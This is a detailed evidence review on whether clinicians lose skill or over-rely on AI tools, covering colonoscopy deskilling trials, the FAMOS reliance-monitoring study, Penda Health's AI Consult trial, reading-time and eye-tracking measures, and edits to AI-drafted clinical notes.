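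Budzyń and Romańczyk became more cautious. They first told GI & Hepatology News that the size of the fall, which appeared at several centres and in most endoscopists, "points to a genuine change in behavior". In a reply published alongside the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, they and a co-author called the study "hypothesis-generating" and called for clinical studies to determine whether the effect was genuine.

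### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more than 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

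| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216/678) | 39.5% (257/651) | 36.3% (173/476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304/1,075) | 26.7% (291/1,088) | 27.2% (284/1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last phases. Individually, six endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

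The odds ratio of 1.03 suggests that the inexperienced endoscopists learned hardly anything, even though their detection rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Three of the seven, who had found relatively few polyps from the start, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the better detectors did most of that phase's procedures. If all seven had kept their first-phase rates, this shift alone would have raised the group's rate to about 36 per cent.

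The trial could also have missed a real loss of skill. In the last phase, the inexperienced endoscopists' patients were older (a median of 61, against 56) and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15 per cent, against 26). Endoscopists in this trial found polyps more often in older patients and less often in those with inflammatory bowel disease, so both changes should have raised detection. The odds ratios in the table adjust for differences between endoscopists but not for these differences between patients. The inexperienced endoscopists' last-phase procedures also took place an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, and ordinary learning over that time could have offset some harm from the AI.

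### Do the two studies conflict?

The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one, partly because the studies used different measures. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size, while in Norway, Pedersen and colleagues counted polyps that the endoscopist judged to be at least 5 mm. If doctors became less alert mainly to tiny adenomas, the Polish measure would detect the change and the Norwegian one would largely miss it. The stable number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation. A loss confined to tiny adenomas would also matter less to patients, because few such adenomas become cancer.

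The Polish measure left out sessile serrated lesions, which are often harder to spot than ordinary adenomas and can also lead to cancer. The Norwegian measure included them if they were large enough. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers agreed that deskilling might be greater for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort.

The endoscopists' exposure to AI differed too. In Poland, they alternated between days with AI and days without it, while in Norway they worked without it only after the AI phase had ended. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear some time after the AI is removed. The experienced endoscopists' last-phase procedures came, on average, about four months after their procedures with AI, so a dip that lasted a few weeks might not show up in their average results for that phase. For a hospital, the Polish conditions are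 closer to a day when the software is down, and the Norwegian conditions to giving it up altogether.

The statistics are also compatible with a modest loss in both countries. The Polish odds ratio has a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89, and the interval for experienced Norwegian endoscopists is 0.76 to 1.12. A true odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 would fit both. At the bottom of the Norwegian interval, the experienced group's detection rate would have fallen from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as much as in Poland.

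A rough calculation from the published figures puts the Norwegian odds ratio for experienced endoscopists at 1.35 times the Polish one, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.97 to 1.86. Chance could explain this difference, since the interval includes 1, but only narrowly. The overlap between the two studies' own intervals therefore does not prove that their results agree. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between the Polish result and the result for inexperienced endoscopists in the Norwegian study, but the Polish study included no inexperienced endoscopists for comparison.

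### A longer study in Japan

If alternating between AI and no AI causes the problem, it should also appear in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025). A Japanese centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms from 2021 to 2023. The study matched 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it, and used CUSUM analysis to track detection over time. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed these colonoscopies.

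Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who started with an adenoma detection rate of at least 25 per cent kept improving in unaided procedures, and the others showed no significant change. This is evidence against a large, general loss of skill from alternating between working with and without AI. However, the study was not randomised, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss.

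Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work for periods with and without AI, in random order. No such trial appears to have reported results yet.

### Trainees who learn with AI

Trainees who use AI from the start may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors could lose. In another letter about the Polish study, the Israeli gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that endoscopists using AI may look for the software's marks rather than for polyps. They fear that trainees who do this will not develop the search patterns of a good endoscopist.

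The only direct test among these studies found the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) followed six new endoscopists in Poland, three trained with AI and three without. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The study examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each endoscopist performed without AI after training.

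Endoscopists who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, compared with 30.3 per cent for those who had not. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5 per cent, compared with 7.1). They spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although withdrawal times were missing for 38 per cent of procedures. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts during training taught these endoscopists to look more thoroughly.

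The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to a training method. The confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, was calculated as if the patients were independent, although each doctor examined 1,000 of them. One unusually careful trainee in the AI group, or one careless trainee in the other, could account for much of the difference. Both groups exceeded the recommended minimum adenoma detection rate of 25 per cent, which shows that training with AI need not leave endoscopists unable to work without it.

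The Norwegian trial is less informative on this point because its inexperienced endoscopists had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. They found more polyps with AI, but the gain did not clearly last after the AI was removed, so the software seems to have helped them while they used it more than it improved their unaided skill.

### Evidence outside endoscopy

There is very little direct evidence from other kinds of clinical AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a search of four databases in July and August 2026, whose scope included studies of unaided performance after exposure to AI. Of the nine studies the review mainly relies on, only the one by Budzyń and colleagues measured such performance. The review classes the finding as a "signal", its label for a result that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. A single author chose the studies, and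 the nine do not include the Norwegian trial, so other relevant work may exist.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support, which shows reduced effort at the time rather than lost skill. In their reply to the letters, they also cite a study of airline pilots whose manual flying skills declined with heavy use of automation. This supports the idea that people lose skills they don't use, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how quickly a radiologist would lose hers.

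A hospital with a chest X-ray tool therefore can't assume that its radiologists will lose six points of detection, or that they will lose none. The tasks differ, since an endoscopist has to steer the camera and expose the bowel wall before she can see a polyp, while a radiologist has the whole image in front of her. The colonoscopy studies also measured how well doctors did with the AI off, but the X-ray tool's hazard log relies on how often a radiologist finds a tumour that the tool has failed to mark. A radiologist might read well when the software is down, because she knows that nothing is helping her, and still miss such a tumour when the software is running.

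## Can a hospital detect changing reliance from its own records?

A hospital can often tell from its own records that radiologists are accepting more of an AI tool's output than they used to. It is much harder to tell whether this is a problem, because agreement rises both when radiologists learn which of the tool's marks to believe and when they stop checking. To distinguish the two, the hospital needs to know which outputs were wrong, and routine records seldom include that.

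### What should the log contain?

For each chest X-ray, a useful log would record the AI's output and software version, the radiologist's decision, whether she saw the output before or after forming her own view, and her reason if she overrode it. Without the software version, the hospital may mistake the effect of an update for a change in its staff. The reason matters because she can override the tool either to dismiss a harmless rib it marked or to report a tumour it missed. For the X-ray tool's hazard log, overrides that catch a missed tumour are far better evidence of whether the radiologist's check still works.

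Few departments seem to keep records this complete. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe, whose AI projects had mostly not yet reached full clinical use. The radiologists usually monitored a tool by going back and comparing its results with the radiology reports by hand. Some large centres do more. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into practice, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes its recent efforts to monitor them. The paper adds that few others have published practical experience.

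The simplest measures are the agreement rate and the override rate, which is the share of outputs that the clinician rejects or changes. The two add up to 100 per cent if clinicians respond to every output, but if they can leave some unanswered, the hospital has to decide how to count those.

Better measures of reliance require knowing whether the clinician saw the AI's advice before or after reaching a judgment. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) have each person answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They point out that we can infer reliance only when the first answer differs from the advice, because a person whose first answer matches it may already have held the same view.

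Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 X-rays for signs of a tumour in this way, and her first answer matches the AI's in 850. The other 150 might divide as follows.

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | She switches | She keeps her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 100 | 70 | 30 (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 20 (over-reliance) | 30 |

She takes good advice 70 per cent of the time and resists bad advice 60 per cent of the time, but neither figure can be worked out from her final agreement rate of 94 per cent. If she switched to the AI's answer in all 150 cases, agreement would reach 100 per cent, and she would have given up 50 right answers.

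Researchers often use this design, but rarely with experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. In 20 of them, participants answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, but 20 of the 22 used novices. In a hospital, if the AI's marks appear as soon as the radiologist opens the image, the radiologist gives no first answer that the hospital could log.

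### FAMOS

The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) is an attempt to monitor reliance on chest X-ray tools without asking readers for a first answer. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes its installation at two NHS trusts. The service analyses data inside each hospital and sends only aggregated results to a central dashboard. It tracks the AI's input images, its findings, and how often readers accept those findings.

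The study was a simulation using X-rays from before September 2024, and no patient's care depended on the readers' decisions. Some of the authors work for Newton's Tree, which provides the platform and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that such monitoring is feasible.

Each trust supplied four readers, all qualified to report chest X-rays independently. Two used one commercial AI product and two used another. Every reader at a site reviewed the same 180 X-rays, though not in the same order, in ten sessions of 18 over three months. Readers looked at the AI's findings and clicked "Accept" if they agreed with all of them or "Reject" if they disagreed with any.

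| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Experienced reporting radiographers | Senior radiology registrars |
| Working conditions | Dedicated sessions | Alongside clinical and on-call duties |
| Agreement, range across readers and sessions | 44% to 89% | 56% to 100% |
| Change in log-odds per session (95% confidence interval) | −0.010 (−0.066 to 0.046) | 0.074 (0.012 to 0.137) |
| P value | 0.721 | 0.020 |
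| Agreement in session 1, from the model | 72% | 71% |
| Agreement in session 10, from the model | 70% | 83% |

The percentages in the last two rows are converted from the published coefficients, which are in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of accepting). At site 2, the log-odds were 0.832 plus 0.074 times the session number. That gives 0.906 in session 1, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 (71 per cent), and 1.572 in session 10, or odds of about 4.8 to 1 (83 per cent).

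The size of the rise is uncertain. The confidence interval is consistent with agreement rising from 71 per cent to anywhere between 73 and 89 per cent by session 10. A rough calculation from the two standard errors suggests that the difference between the sites was only just statistically significant.

Even that may be too strong a conclusion, because the model gave each reader a separate starting level but gave all four readers at a site the same rate of change. If some readers at site 2 became more accepting and others less, four people are too few to establish a general trend.

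Luis and colleagues suggest that experience and workload may explain the difference between the sites, since the registrars fitted the reviews around their other work. The software may also have contributed, because readers had to choose a reason from a list when they clicked "Reject" but not when they clicked "Accept". This gave a tired registrar a small incentive to accept, whatever she thought of the AI.

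The abstract says the rise suggests "evolving automation bias", but the results section acknowledges that the study can't distinguish automation bias from well-founded trust, because it had no record of which AI outputs were correct. Every X-ray did have an original radiology report, which the researchers hid from the readers. Comparing the AI's findings with those reports would have given at least a rough indication of whether readers were accepting more errors.

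FAMOS also lost raw data on images and AI findings from site 2, because the platform kept it for only 30 days and the researchers extracted it too late. A hospital that lost the same data in live use would see agreement rising but be unable to check whether the images or the AI's findings had changed at the same time.

### How does a CUSUM chart track one reader?

A regression like the one above describes a whole period after it has ended. A hospital can update a CUSUM chart after every case and keep a separate one for each radiologist. Luis and colleagues set the reference for site 2 at 0.70, the readers' pooled baseline agreement rate. If *x* is 1 when the reader accepts the AI's output and 0 when she rejects it, her total after *n* cases is

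*S*ₙ = (*x*₁ − 0.70) + (*x*₂ − 0.70) + … + (*x*ₙ − 0.70)

Each acceptance adds 0.30 to a running total and each rejection subtracts 0.70, so the total stays near zero for a reader who accepts 70 per cent of outputs. At that rate, a reader would accept an average of 12.6 outputs in a session of 18 cases, so a reader who accepts 13 gains 0.4. The reader in the following example is invented, but her agreement rises by about as much as the model's estimate for site 2.

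| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of 18 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Running total | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 11.6 | 14.0 |

Chance also moves the total, by larger amounts as cases accumulate, so the control limits curve outwards. If the reader's true rate stayed at 70 per cent and the cases were independent, the standard deviation of the total after *n* cases would be √(*n* × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 6.1 after 180 cases. Limits of two and three standard deviations would then be about 12 and 18. The invented reader's total of 14 has crossed the narrower limit but not the wider one. At the end of session 9 it had crossed neither. With the narrower limit, a hospital could detect change sooner but would get more false alarms, especially if it checked every radiologist's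 chart after every case.

None of the eight FAMOS readers crossed a limit. At site 2, one reader's total climbed towards the upper limit, one fell, one stayed near zero and one fluctuated. These charts are hard to reconcile with the regression. If all four readers had matched its estimate for site 2, each would have finished about 13 above zero, or about 53 combined, but the charts as described seem to show a smaller rise.

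When all readers share a reference rate, a change in a reader's behaviour appears as a bend in the CUSUM line. A steady slope may mean only that her usual rate differs from the reference. For example, a reader who accepted 60 per cent of outputs in every session would lose 1.8 points each time and finish 18 below zero without changing her behaviour. Luis and colleagues, however, interpret the falling line as a reader becoming more independent of the AI. A hospital could avoid this confusion by taking each radiologist's reference rate from her own early cases, if it had enough of them to estimate her rate.

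### Why is a rising agreement rate ambiguous?

Let *q* be the share of AI outputs that are correct, *a* the share of correct outputs that clinicians accept, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The agreement rate is then

*A* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

The hospital can get *A* from a log of acceptances and may have an estimate of *q* from local testing, but that leaves one equation with two unknowns. If the tool is right 80 per cent of the time and agreement rises from 71 to 83 per cent, as in the model for site 2, two quite different groups of readers could produce this rise.

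| Readers | Period | Correct outputs accepted (*a*) | Wrong outputs accepted (*b*) | Agreement (*A*) | Accepted errors, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to trust correct outputs | Start | 82% | 27% | 71% | 5.4% |
| Learn to trust correct outputs | End | 97% | 27% | 83% | 5.4% |
| Stop catching errors | Start | 85% | 15% | 71% | 3% |
| Stop catching errors | End | 85% | 75% | 83% | 15% |

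The first group now serves patients better, because it rejects fewer correct findings and accepts no more wrong ones. The second group accepts five times as many wrong findings as before. The two groups' agreement rates match at the start and at the end, so no CUSUM chart of agreement could distinguish them.

Agreement can also rise when clinicians have not changed. If a software update raised *q* from 80 to 90 per cent, the first group's agreement at the end of the period would rise from 83 to 90 per cent, even though the group accepted the same shares of correct and wrong outputs.

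The equation does show that if clinicians accept more outputs than the tool gets right, some of the outputs they accept must be wrong. With *q* at 80 per cent and agreement at 83 per cent, accepted errors make up at least 3 per cent of all cases. If agreement reached 95 per cent, they would make up at least 15 per cent. The hospital can draw this conclusion without reviewing any images, but only if its estimate of *q* applies to its current patients and software and "correct" means the same thing in both figures. In FAMOS, for example, one wrong finding among several was enough reason to reject the whole output.

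The agreement rate is least useful for rare misses. In the earlier example, the tool missed 10 of every 100 tumours, and radiologists went from finding 8 of those 10 to finding 5. If 1 in 100 chest X-rays shows a tumour, radiologists would agree with the tool on only 3 more X-rays in every 10,000, a rise of 0.03 percentage points. Ordinary variation would hide a change that small, even though three more patients would leave with an undetected tumour.

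To estimate *b*, the hospital needs cases where it knows the AI was wrong. It could have a second radiologist read a sample, wait for later scans and biopsies, or run a seeded error test. Each method takes time, and biopsy results mostly cover patients whom someone already suspected of having cancer.

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, shows what hospitals can learn when the correct diagnosis is known. Consultants and junior residents agreed with the AI at similar rates, in 84.1 and 81.4 per cent of readings respectively. But when they disagreed with it, consultants were right 45 per cent of the time and junior residents only 33 per cent. A hospital that encouraged both groups to override the AI more often could therefore get quite different results from each. Counting only disagreements also leaves out the cases in which the reader and the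 AI made the same mistake.

### Do clicks record what clinicians really decided?

In live care, a hospital often has to ask clinicians whether they agreed with the tool. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* includes 8,406 such responses from 33 users of a breast-screening tool in Moscow, who agreed with it 79.2 per cent of the time. The developer was improving the tool in response to repeated testing, so this figure may combine results from better and worse versions.

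Radiologists' clicks on an agree/disagree button may not accurately record whether they agreed with the AI. Unilabs, a diagnostics company with 15 AI products in use across seven countries, checked the button responses against cases where it already knew the radiologist and AI had agreed. The button recorded only 70 per cent agreement. Balci reports this in *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, citing a March 2026 webinar by Geraldine Dean, the company's clinical lead for AI, but does not explain the gap. Radiologists might have clicked carelessly, or used "disagree" to complain about something other than the diagnosis.

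An error of 30 percentage points is larger than the whole rise at FAMOS site 2. If radiologists' clicking habits change over time, a hospital could see a trend in reliance that doesn't exist. If those habits stay constant, the clicks might still show the direction of a real change, even though the measured level is wrong.

A hospital can also compare the AI's output with the report the radiologist already has to write. Unilabs tested this on about 1,000 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, using a language model to extract from each report whether the radiologist had found a clot. The figures were closer to the judgement of four independent radiologists than the button data were. For another product, which produces more than 100 findings per case, Dean's team compared language-model extraction with human review of 100,000 cases. The model took three days, and the human reviewers had not finished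 after 64 days.

These figures come second-hand from the blog of deepc, a company that sells AI monitoring software. Dean and colleagues described the Unilabs monitoring programme in the *Korean Journal of Radiology* in 2025, and Luis and colleagues cite it as one of the few that cover how readers interact with AI as well as technical reliability. Even when extraction is accurate, a report records the radiologist's conclusion but not whether she reached it before or after looking at the AI's marks.

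### What did Penda Health learn from its logs?

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has published a much more detailed log from routine care. Its clinicians use AI Consult, a program that sends their notes to the language model GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red produces a pop-up that she must acknowledge, though she can keep her original decision.

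Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, analysed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between late January and mid-April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians the tool. For the others, the tool ran in "shadow mode", checking their notes and logging its signals without showing them. Penda could therefore see how often clinicians left problems uncorrected when they saw no alerts, in the same clinics and weeks as the clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

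The study tracked two measures. A visit "started red" if the tool's first check of any part of the notes was red, and it was "left in red" if the last check of any part was still red.

| Measure | With alerts, start | With alerts, end | Shadow mode, start | Shadow mode, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in red | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% | 40% |
| Started red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% | 45–50% |

At first, clinicians who could see the alerts left almost as many visits in red as those who couldn't. Penda reviewed the alerts, found most of them sound, and concluded that staff were missing or ignoring good advice. It also found that the system was often too slow, so some alerts arrived after the clinician had moved on. It made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. The rate then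 fell by about half. We can't tell how much of the fall came from the faster software and how much from the other two changes.

The left-in-red rate varied widely between clinicians. The best tenth reduced theirs from 20 per cent or less to zero. Among the clinicians with the highest rates, it rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had generally disengaged. A hospital that looked only at the overall trend would have missed this rise.

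The fall in visits that started red suggests that clinicians learned to avoid problems before the tool pointed them out, which would be the opposite of deskilling. But the study did not test them without the tool. They may also have learned to write notes that the tool would not flag. By the end, notes in the AI group had a median length of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group.

This risk grew once Penda began ranking its staff on the measure, because a clinician can clear a red alert by improving either her notes or her care. Korom and colleagues raise a similar concern about their language-model raters. The models' ratings showed 19 to 22 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while physicians' ratings showed 13 per cent fewer. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, so their result is better evidence of a real improvement. But they also worked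 from the written notes and could have mistaken fuller notes for better care.

A red signal was also an imperfect sign of error. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46 per cent of the visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, 35 per cent of those that ended in yellow and 21 per cent of those that ended in green. For the choice of tests, the colours were unrelated to errors. Because physicians found no diagnostic error in most visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, pushing clinicians to clear every red could make some decisions worse.

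The green signals matter more for automation bias. A clinician who sees green may stop thinking about the case, and about a fifth of the diagnoses that ended in green were wrong. Penda's two measures detect under-reliance well, but both count only what happens around red alerts, so they could not detect this problem and would miss nearly all over-reliance.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were less informative. Clinicians rated only 12.5 per cent of the tool's 155,450 responses, and 94.5 per cent of those ratings were positive. Staff who ignored the tool may not have rated it either, so the ratings may leave out their views.

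The records from early in the study had a more serious gap. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool had produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Penda had not yet begun recording whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, and the alerts were not yet reliably visible, so nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them. The hospital should look at how its staff respond to alerts if she saw and rejected the advice, or at the software if the alert never reached her.

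Penda later tested AI Consult in a randomised trial of nearly 10,000 patient visits to 16 clinics. According to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), six independent Kenyan family physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of those whose clinicians did not. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but neither comparison established a benefit. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe but reports no significant effect on short-term patient outcomes.

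Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told WEMU that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures, because such failures are so rare in primary care. A single hospital would take years to see that many patients. If its clinicians started to use a tool less carefully, the hospital would probably not detect the harm from patient outcomes in time to prevent more of it.

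## How can attention and error-catching be tested during routine care?

A hospital can test whether radiologists still check an AI tool's output by timing them, tracking their eyes, reviewing what they change, asking them about the tool, or having them read scans without it. These measures show more about how clinicians work than an agreement chart does, but a change in any of them may not mean that radiologists are checking less carefully. Seeded error tests, which measure whether radiologists catch planted errors, are more direct but need the most care, because a planted error must never reach a real patient's report.

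### Reading time

Reading time takes almost no effort to collect, because viewing software can log when a radiologist opens an image and when she submits her report. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in the German breast screening programme. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and each radiologist chose, for each examination, whether to use a viewer with AI.

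The AI tagged 57 per cent of examinations as normal. It also classed about 1.5 per cent as highly suspicious, but the viewer did not show this at first. If the radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, an alert called the safety net marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations the AI tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those it left unclassified and 99 seconds for safety-net examinations. Radiologists may be right to spend less time on the normal-tagged group. When at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, radiologists found only 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged examinations, or about 1 in 7,700, so extra time probably does more good elsewhere. But the short reading time could also reflect lost vigilance, if the tag led radiologists to stop searching before they would have found a cancer.

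The reading times alone can't show whether the tag made radiologists read faster, because the researchers couldn't measure times in the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer. Images that are easy for the AI are probably easy for people too, so radiologists might have read them just as fast without a tag.

For another clue, we can compare the cancers they found in each group among the examinations the AI tagged as normal. This is possible because the AI also classified the control group's examinations in the background.

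| Examinations tagged as normal | At least one reader used the AI viewer | Neither reader used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled for more tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

With the AI viewer, radiologists recalled slightly more of these women, which does not suggest that they were passing images as normal without reading them carefully. But they found 20 cancers, little more than half of the about 36 they would have found at the control group's rate. A rough calculation suggests that chance could only just explain the gap, and the figures are not adjusted for differences between the groups. Even if lost vigilance explained all 16 missing cancers, the safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and the adjusted detection rate for all examinations was higher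 with AI (6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7).

A hospital that wants to use reading time to monitor attention with its chest X-ray tool should start logging it before the tool arrives, then compare each radiologist's later times with her earlier ones on similar images. Medians are safer than means, because an image left open during a phone call is recorded as a long read. In Germany, the mean for examinations tagged normal was 39 seconds, more than twice the median. If a radiologist's times on unmarked X-rays kept falling for months, the hospital would have good reason to test how many tumours she catches, but the falling times alone would not show that she was missing any.

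### Eye tracking

An eye tracker can show which parts of an image a radiologist looked at. In the set-up described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), a small device in front of the screen shines infrared light at the radiologist's eyes, and a camera uses the reflections to track where she is looking.

That description comes from *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), a study led by Jessie Gommers. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, radiologists' gaze covered 11.1 per cent of the breast area without AI and 9.5 per cent with it, while their time on the suspicious region rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Total reading time hardly changed, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the shift. The radiologists also detected cancer more accurately with AI, and Gommers and colleagues interpret the narrower gaze as a more efficient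 search.

A narrower search is efficient as long as the AI marks the right place. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a July 2026 study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. When the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell by 32 percentage points, and they fixated less. This is evidence of errors of omission, which most of the experiments on wrong advice did not test.

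In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tried the method on chest X-rays with three radiologists. Each read 180 images with boxes that supposedly came from an AI, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers had arranged for the boxes to mark 96 of 120 lesions correctly. On those 96 images, the radiologists' eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes, but they took 4.9 seconds longer overall. They also looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs with boxes, whereas coverage had fallen in mammography. All three radiologists read with the boxes first, so they may simply have hurried through the second session.

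On 12 other images, no box marked the lesion or anything else. One radiologist got 2 of these 12 right with the boxes switched on and 8 with them off. The other two did slightly better with the boxes on. The first radiologist also read fastest and, on the correctly marked images, covered a median of only 53 per cent of the lungs, compared with 86 and 74 per cent for the others. This narrow search was largely a personal habit, since the same radiologist covered only 47 per cent without boxes. A reviewer using eye tracking to spot over-reliance could therefore mistake such a habit for an effect of the AI.

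Eye tracking is also awkward to run, and it suits occasional studies better than daily monitoring. Matsumoto and colleagues calibrated the tracker before every session, but still could not use 22 of one radiologist's 96 images from the second session because too much gaze data was missing. Staff may dislike having a camera on their eyes all day. A gaze record would also count it as attention when a radiologist looks straight at a tumour but mistakes it for a harmless shadow.

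### What do clinicians change in AI-drafted notes?

A hospital that uses an ambient scribe can compare the AI draft with the note the clinician signs. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 200 notes by 73 clinicians in California. The researchers grouped the changes into 713 edits, each of which could fall into several categories. Forty per cent involved tests, procedures or orders, 30 per cent symptoms, 27 per cent medication and 26 per cent diagnoses. Changes of terminology (12 per cent) and style (7 per cent) were less common.

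Some of these edits could matter a great deal to a patient, such as replacing "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with a dose of 500 mg. Others made a claim more cautious, for instance by changing "due to" to "likely due to". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) similarly found that when clinicians replaced parts of a draft, they added cautious wording more often than they removed it. We can't tell from either finding how many errors clinicians caught. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, and they sampled only notes that clinicians had edited.

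Clinicians also edit for reasons that have little to do with errors. The same group interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen talked about protecting the accuracy of the record. One draft, for example, had given a patient her spouse's transplant history. More talked about adding specialist detail (25), meeting billing and legal requirements (25) or making the note more professional and quicker to read (26).

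Many edits put back information that the draft left out. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 drafts with the final notes in a Melbourne emergency department. Doctors added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. An automated comparison with the transcripts suggested that 722 of the 872 additions (83 per cent) repeated information already in the transcripts. Frequent edits may therefore be better evidence that the draft was poor than that the doctor checked it carefully.

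### Do edit rates fall over time?

Studies that follow editing over months seem rare. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from 1,295 clinicians at a Swedish healthcare provider over 18 months. Some of the authors work for Tandem Health, which makes the scribe, but the analyst does not. Among edited notes, the median editing time was 84.0 seconds in a clinician's first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards. Clinicians left 42.4 per cent of notes unedited in the early period and 41.2 per cent later, although the paper's totals put the overall share nearer 37 per cent.

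These figures show no steady decline in editing, but they can't rule out a decline in checking. Sanmark and colleagues could not tell whether a clinician who left a draft unedited had put it in the record unchanged, corrected it there, or discarded it and written her own. If clinicians came to discard fewer drafts and sign more unread, the unedited share could stay the same. The scribe logs when a draft moves into the record, so a hospital could at least separate out the discarded ones.

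Edits might become rarer because the drafts have improved. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, doctors said that updates had made the language more formal and reduced duplicate diagnoses. Developers can also use the edits to improve the model, as in *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which separates edits that most clinicians would make from those that reflect personal taste. Clinicians adapt too. Some whom Guo and colleagues interviewed had started to say findings aloud, such as a rash on the right arm, so that the scribe would include them and leave less to fix later.

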